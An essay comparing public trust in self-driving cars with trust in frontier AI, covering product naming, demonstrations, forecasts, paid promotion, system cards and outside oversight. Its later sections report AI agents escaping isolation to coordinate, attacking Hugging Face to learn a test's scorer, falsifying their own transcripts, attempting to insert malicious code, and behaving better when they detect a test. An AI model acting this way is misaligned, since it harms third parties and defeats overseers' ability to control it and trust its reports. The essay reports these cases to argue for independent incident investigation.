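The people who trust self-driving systems too much are mostly not the people who distrust them. Owners who answer surveys have used a system for months without trouble, while most respondents to surveys of the public have never used one and know about the technology from the news, which reports crashes but not uneventful trips.

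One person can hold both attitudes. When the AAA Foundation asked drivers how much they trusted each level of automation to reduce the likelihood of a crash, they trusted Level 2 most. The IIHS crash studies, by contrast, found a clear benefit for Waymo's Level 4 cars and little for partial automation. The drivers' answer is understandable. The Foundation cites other research suggesting that Level 2 systems can improve safety, Waymo's record covers only city streets in a few places, and most of the results are recent. Drivers may also reasonably prefer a system that lets them intervene.

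Calling Level 2 cars "self-driving" probably makes two mistakes more common. Owners may look away from the road. When one of them crashes, people read that a self-driving car has crashed, and some of them trust robotaxis less, even though robotaxis don't depend on a driver's attention.

The last step in this argument, that Tesla crashes make people afraid of Waymos, rests mostly on Brannon's judgment and on experiments with other kinds of algorithms. It is consistent with a January 2024 AAA survey, in which four in ten drivers either believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep or were unsure whether they could. Someone who thinks such cars are already on sale has no reason to distinguish Tesla's crashes from those of driverless cars.

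People have not become more trusting as they have learned the difference, though, which suggests that confusion is not the main cause of their distrust. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports that the research company J.D. Power found 58 percent of Americans correctly defined full automation in 2026, up from 43 percent two years earlier, but its index of confidence in the technology did not move. The AAA Foundation's respondents trusted the highest levels of automation least, even though they had just watched a video about the levels. Clearer language would help owners use their cars more safely, but it may do much less to persuade people to ride in a robotaxi.

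A general question about "a self-driving vehicle" also has no single correct answer. The NTSB later found serious failures in how Uber ran its tests, so a person who pictured the company's test car in April 2018 had good reason to be afraid. A Phoenix resident who pictured a Waymo in 2026 had much less reason to be. Lee and See would say that such trust lacks specificity, and pollsters could measure it better by asking about particular services.

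### Musk, politics and AI

Some people may dislike self-driving cars because they dislike Musk, who is the technology's best-known promoter and has become a divisive political figure. AAA's question leaves people free to picture a Tesla. But the timing fits poorly. AAA found slightly less fear in January 2025 than a year before, even though Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024. Fear was also as high in 2017, when few people had political feelings about him, as in any later year. To measure his effect, a pollster would need to ask the same people repeatedly about Musk, their party and a named service such as Waymo.

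A general unease about AI could also explain some of the distrust, particularly the jump after ChatGPT appeared. It would not explain why the AAA Foundation found people becoming more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with automated cars, taxis and buses. In 2019, 53 percent of drivers were comfortable with self-driving people movers at airports and theme parks, but only 19 percent would let a fully self-driving vehicle carry their children or loved ones. People seem to judge the particular job and its dangers, and a train on a track can't swerve into oncoming traffic.

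Some people object to self-driving cars for reasons other than fear of crashes. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars, and Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they fear job losses most. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human drivers. Someone worried about taxi drivers' jobs may accept Waymo's safety figures and still not want its cars in the city.

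## How AI companies present frontier models

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, communicate with the public in the same ways as carmakers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others choose product names, film demonstrations, make forecasts, pay online presenters and publish their own test scores. But many bold claims about AI have come true within a year or two, and AI companies also warn the public that their technology could be dangerous.

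### Copilots, agents and employees

Microsoft calls its AI assistant Copilot, a fairly modest name. In the British survey of car features, people expected less of "Co-pilot" than of "Autopilot". But Microsoft has given the name to many different products. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Microsoft change or drop some of its claims about these products, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). Fast Company Middle East explains that a line about Copilot working across all of a user's data could mislead a customer who didn't know which Copilot it meant.

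Calling software an "agent" implies that it can do more than a chatbot, which only returns text. An agent takes actions towards a goal, such as routing an invoice for payment. Some companies now describe agents as co-workers. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, cite Microsoft offering agents as a way to "scale your team" and Amazon calling them "intelligent teammates". They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

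The researchers then gave managers five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a person had. Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference. Among managers whose organisations already put AI on their org charts, those who heard "AI employee" caught 16 percent fewer errors than those who heard "AI tool". They also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one manager described an agent named Kevin and said that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

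This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the effect appeared only in a subgroup of at most about 290 people, split among three labels. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors without mentioning that this result came only from the subgroup.

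### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their publications and correspondence. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order instead adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition would seem to include spam filters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

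Trump's stated reason for the change was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as part of an effort by politicians and executives to counter a public backlash against AI and data centres. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has started calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Representatives of some AI companies told Lawler they would use the term with the government, while others didn't expect it to spread further.

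The new name looks like a publicity mistake. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 percent of respondents preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" sounds far more worrisome (eNCA, *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn*, 2026).

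The federal government's use of "superintelligence" for AI in general also blurs a distinction that the public debate needs. When Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence, a listener who follows the federal usage could have taken him to mean every chatbot. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies use both terms, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" have "AI" in their names. European regulators pushed Tesla towards a plainer name for its driver assistance, whereas the US government chose a grander name for AI.

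### How much a label changes trust

The closest experiments on these words predate ChatGPT. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked each of 397 people about one of ten terms for a decision-making system. People thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more competent, complex and human than "algorithm" or "automated system". In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that assigned work to employees or evaluated them. They trusted it less when the text called it "artificial intelligence" than when it said "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model". A term can therefore make a system sound both more capable and less trustworthy, and "super intelligence" may do the same.

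The effect varied by task. The term "sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust for evaluating employees and the least for assigning them work. The choice among the ten terms didn't affect whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as reading X-rays.

Experiments have found that language that makes AI sound human has little immediate effect on readers, though critics often object to it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of invented products, one described in human terms and the other in mechanical ones, and asked which they would trust. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the one described in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people read several pages of journalism and company writing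 about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording barely affected their views on jobs, loss of control or safety testing. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially.

Names seem to matter more for cars, possibly because "Autopilot" suggests that drivers can take their hands off the wheel, while "intelligent" gives users no indication of whether to check an answer. Hou and colleagues caution that they measured the effect of a single reading, so years of exposure could still have an effect.

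### Demonstrations

In December 2023 Google released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini", in which a man draws a duck, plays hand games and chats while Google's new model seems to watch him and reply aloud immediately. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported the next day that Google's staff had instead given the model still images and typed prompts. In one scene Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a moving hand, but Google's own account of the method shows that staff gave it three photographs and a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in a note with the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the man's spoken questions had been typed.

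The Gemini video, like Tesla's 2016 film of a car driving itself, presented a hoped-for product as a finished one. Unlike Tesla, Google later delivered roughly what it had shown. By May 2025, people could hold a spoken conversation with Gemini about whatever their phone's camera was pointed at.

Companies now also demonstrate their models on unsolved mathematical problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list online, answered that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post.

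Thirteen months later OpenAI released a real solution to a much more famous problem, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Its AI disproved the conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, reports on the result. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified it.

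A checked proof is better evidence than a film of one good drive, because the theorem is true no matter how many attempts failed first. But the failed attempts still matter to anyone who wants to know how often the model is right. OpenAI chose what to release, just as Tesla's testers chose which drives to post.

### Forecasts that came true

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the industry by September. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. Amodei was too optimistic about the date but largely right about the direction.

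Some cautious forecasts have missed by more. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to take at least several years to solve the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a math test from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high on it to be told apart.

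People who discounted every technology company's forecasts because of Musk's missed robotaxi dates would have badly underestimated AI in mathematics, so each forecast about AI deserves separate scrutiny. Part of the difference may be that a model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times at no risk to anyone, and one correct proof is enough, while an unsupervised car has to be right almost every time.

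### Paid presenters and a talk show

AI companies pay online creators, as Waymo did. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Microsoft and Google had paid some creators hundreds of thousands of dollars for campaigns lasting several months. According to *Wired*, a non-profit lobby group called Build American AI has also paid creators to promote American AI and present China's as a threat. The group is linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

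In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought the daily technology talk show TBPN, saying the show would keep its editorial independence. This may be true, but the show interviews people from companies that compete with OpenAI or invest in AI, so OpenAI has an interest in many of its subjects. A sponsor's name on a single video is also easier to notice than the owner of a show someone watches every day.

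Most viewers can try a chatbot themselves, so they can check paid praise for it more easily than a film about a robotaxi in one Phoenix suburb. They can't test claims about China or the effect of AI on jobs this way, which makes the lobby groups' campaigns the greater concern. These reports document payments and a purchase, but not how many people changed their minds.

### Benchmark scores and system cards

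When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. Much of the evidence consists of benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of problems that the model solved. These scores show what a model can do under test, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, which a crash rate is meant to measure for a car.

To calculate such a rate for a chatbot, a company would have to divide the number of wrong answers by the total. It knows how many answers its model gives, but many wrong ones go unnoticed, and there are no police reports to record them as there are for car crashes. The harm from an error also varies far more than on the road, from a wrong date in a school essay to a wrong dose of medicine. A single rate for all tasks would mean little, so a useful one would have to cover one kind of task.

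Developers sometimes publish results that are more relevant to users than examination scores. In its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, OpenAI reported that, on prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65 percent smaller for GPT-5 than for its earlier model o3. But because the comparison is with an older OpenAI model, a patient can't use it to judge whether the chatbot is more reliable than a pharmacist.

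Companies that sell AI for offices prefer to advertise productivity, and their figures can be weaker than they look. Fast Company Middle East reports that Microsoft supported its claims about Copilot with a study that measured only "a perception of productivity". The National Advertising Division did accept some of Microsoft's claims about what the product can do.

### Advertising the danger

Carmakers put their warnings in the manual rather than in their publicity, but AI companies have publicized theirs since at least February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later. Meta is trying to build superintelligence, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned more recently that people could hardly keep control of one "1000x smarter" than humans in every field, as Giella reports.

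Some people see this as marketing, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Others suspect a political motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it.

One argument that the warnings are sincere is that they can turn buyers and voters against the companies, and that some firms have accepted a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days. That is a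 small benefit to the public, but six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, so it is hard to see the announcement as only advertising.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that such warnings influence people. But the warnings are mostly about society's future, and worrying about losing control of AI in ten years does not teach a user to check the legal advice she received this morning. The warnings might even lead her to trust that advice more, since they describe a machine of extraordinary ability, though no experiment described here tested that.

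### What the public thinks

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), from Our World in Data, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In one of the five, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

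These polls measure attitudes to AI as a whole and its effects on society, so they can't show whether people trust a chatbot's answers too much or too little. AI is also widely used at work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used it there at least a few times a year. Many people must therefore be wary of AI and still use it, whereas the people who trusted self-driving cars too much and those who feared them were mostly different people.

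### Relying on wrong answers

Chatbot warnings can be as easy to miss as the small print in the Mercedes commercial. In 2026 ITPro reported that Microsoft's terms of use described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. Microsoft confirmed that the terms needed updating. Office Watch points out that the clause applied only to individuals, since businesses have separate terms. But someone using the free version could reasonably wonder why a product called Copilot was unfit for important advice.

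More prominent warnings may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that it was an AI, and others saw a warning that it tended to agree with users, either alone or with a description of the effects. Both versions of the warning slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. Similarly, some drivers knew they had to watch the road and still overestimated what the car could do.

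People do learn when they find out that an answer was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants hard two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and let them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the chatbot that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded participants 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better.

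Participants mostly trusted the chatbot at first and became cautious only after seeing evidence of its mistakes. In another of the four experiments, where everyone received feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time.

The experiments show that people are poor at detecting a bad adviser from the conversation alone, even after several conversations. The figures don't measure how often ChatGPT misleads its users, because commercial chatbots aren't designed to argue for wrong answers, the researchers picked questions that people find hard, and the participants in the first experiment were 123 psychology students.

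Feedback is also the biggest difference between AI and driving. A driver usually notices when her car drifts out of its lane, though perhaps too late. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code will often see a mistake within seconds, but a person who asks whether a mole looks harmless could wait months to learn the answer was wrong.

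## Who checks claims about frontier models

When chatbot users don't find out that an answer was wrong, someone else has to measure how often the model fails. Crash investigators, reporting rules, courts and robotaxi passengers provided this kind of check for cars. Partial versions of all four now exist for frontier AI, but AI companies still control much of what outsiders can see.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

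In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of how well they could attack software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack had previously seemed to involve only one or two agents.

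OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the incident and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, hired advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. It also agreed to an outside inquiry by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The inquiry's report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's.

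The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, agreed a list of seven questions, and could redact anything that was not already public. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

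The NTSB decides for itself what to investigate. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, it traced the operator's inattention to the company's poor safety culture. If its investigators had worked under METR's terms, they could have reported that the operator was looking at her phone, but not whether Uber had supervised her properly. To its credit, OpenAI invited METR's team back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and let them publish findings that embarrassed the company.

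The evidence was also harder to examine than a wrecked car. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not query it or rerun the test. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI to read them, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They warn that the AI made errors and that they probably did not catch them all. Some of the agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the ones the team found were small and easy to spot.

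Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators do not face this pressure because they do not depend on companies to invite them back.

### A testing institute investigates itself

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28, during a test of the models' hacking ability. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by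 GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI admitted mistakes in its setup. According to Cyber Daily, it had given the models tasks with no apparent solution and had wrongly assumed it did not need to tell them not to deceive people. OpenAI's agents had also faced impossible tasks, so such tasks are probably a cause that developers can fix.

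In its October follow-up inquiry, AISI was able to replay the scenario, which METR could not do at OpenAI. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. The improvement is therefore hard to interpret, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Volkswagen created a similar problem when it deliberately programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

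AISI commissioned this inquiry into its own work and published its errors, but an outside body would have been better placed to judge whether AISI should have run the test that way.

AISI also depends on companies to give it access, whereas a carmaker under investigation by NHTSA cannot simply refuse. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. In December a British minister told Parliament that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true.

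Neither Britain nor the United States seems to have a body with a standing duty to investigate serious AI incidents, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. That would be an improvement, but companies could still choose which researchers to admit and what to show them.

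### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR had much more time at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" and argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess.

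METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had caused most of the increase. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

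Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Tesla had made a similar argument about competitors when it tried to keep its crash narratives secret. Anthropic has an additional justification because it also argues that AI is advancing too quickly. If that is right, publishing ways to speed it up could harm the public as well as Anthropic. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more.

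The argument against publishing the evidence is a weaker reason not to share it in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted report in November, and Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish evidence but does not rule out showing it to a committee.

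Sharing secrets more widely carries some risk. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Still, the arrangement for frontier models is less accountable than the one for cars. When Tesla redacts a crash narrative, NHTSA can still read it and press for a recall. METR read Anthropic's evidence but has no power to make the company do anything. Byrne's committee, which answers to the public, has not seen the evidence.

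The public learns more from METR's report than from Tesla's blank entries, because METR had the right to disclose that its report was redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. METR also described the kinds of evidence that were missing. But these disclosures don't let anyone repeat the analysis. NHTSA's claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent looked sound until Randy Whitfield obtained the data and found that mileage data were missing.

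METR has also shown that it will contradict companies that give it access. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. The public version of the next report, in August, said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

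METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests the review may have influenced the announcement, though Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

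### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company without its consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with its internal records. It has not announced any findings.

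The Federal Trade Commission's earlier AI cases were much simpler. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, though the tool was right only 53 percent of the time in a test on general writing. Texas settled a case in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its medical software made fewer than one severe error per 100,000 outputs. Regulators could check these claims because each concerned one product doing one job. Claims that a general-purpose model is "safe" or "aligned" are harder to disprove.

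California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability was also central to the Autopilot cases, in which NHTSA argued that Tesla should have designed for inattentive drivers. Wijk and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, which could help California's case. OpenAI could answer that using a message board is very different from attacking another company, and that nobody had seen agents cooperate on this scale. The court has not yet ruled.

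### Reporting rules and auditors

Lawmakers have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, as NHTSA has required of carmakers since 2021.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Five days for a serious crash | In force since 2021, relaxed in 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
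| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

A carmaker must report a crash if its driving system was on shortly beforehand, whether or not the system was to blame. Applying California's definition of a "critical safety incident" for AI takes much more judgement. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it may qualify only under a category for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That category excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, so a company's lawyers would have room to dispute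 whether an incident qualifies.

The public will also learn less about AI incidents than about self-driving car crashes, because California keeps individual AI reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

Britain has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI whether these were still enough after the Hugging Face attack and what reporting rules applied (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

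In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31. The auditors may therefore start work before they know what standard to apply. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor paid by the company it checks has a reason to please it. METR avoids that problem by refusing payment, but it would need other funding to do this work for every company indefinitely. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the first part of 2026.

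### Where the comparison with cars fails

AI has no equivalent of the SAE levels, which define who is supposed to watch the road. Developers publish safety policies with thresholds they set themselves, then judge whether they have crossed them. A shared scale could probably classify uses instead of models, just as an SAE level applies to a feature and not to a whole car. The same model might draft an email for a person to check and also run unsupervised on a company's servers. The scale would have to specify who checks the work and whether that person could realistically catch a mistake.

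There is also no agreed way to count incidents or exposure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few percent of them. But the agents recruited and helped one another, so it is unclear whether to count 700 incidents or one. The test also contained impossible tasks, which makes the percentage weak evidence about ordinary office work. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police record crashes, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often human programmers break into other companies.

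Many harms from AI are hard to trace, whereas a car crash leaves a damaged car at a known place and time. Bad advice from a chatbot may leave no record. AISI learned of its incident because its security staff noticed unusual traffic, and a less watchful organisation might have missed it.

Models also change faster than investigators work. The NTSB took 16 months to report on Joshua Brown's death, but its findings were still useful because Tesla was still selling Autopilot. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, when newer ones were already in use. Anthropic's risk reports cover events until a month before publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers that delay long now, though it would have seemed fine to him a year earlier. A finding about a cause, such as the danger of giving agents impossible tasks, should stay useful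 longer than a measured failure rate.

The most important difference is the possible size of the harm. NHTSA changed its mind about Autopilot after reviewing hundreds of crashes, each of which killed or injured a few people at most. AI developers warn of engineered diseases and of losing control of their systems, and society could not safely wait for hundreds of examples of either. People disagree about how likely these harms are, but if they are possible, investigators have to learn mainly from near misses, such as the two incidents in July. Car regulators have little practice with this because federal crash reports omit near misses.

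### The case for releasing models sooner

Some people argue that wide use is the best check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that releasing gradually more capable systems gives people and institutions time to understand them and adapt. On this view, a company that holds a model back for safety also keeps millions of users from finding its faults.

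Tesla enthusiasts filmed the errors by its driving software that alerted critics and regulators, and outsiders could verify Waymo's safety record only because its cars had driven millions of miles in public. Users can also learn about AI from experience, but the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that they do so mainly when they find out the right answer.

Companies can also use a model internally while delaying its release. thezvi discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. If the strongest models stay inside the companies, the public's impression of AI will be out of date, and only employees and invited evaluators will be able to correct it.

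People learn from experience mostly about frequent, visible mistakes. Users of a widely released model that is nearly always right could become complacent, as many Autopilot drivers did after uneventful trips. Wide release also gives the model to people who want to misuse it, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, it cannot take them back.

An earlier release would not have exposed the Hugging Face attack either, since it began in OpenAI's internal testing. Altman's argument is persuasive for chatbots whose mistakes users can notice and survive. To check agents working inside the companies, outsiders would need a right of access that does not depend on the company's consent, and so far they don't have one.
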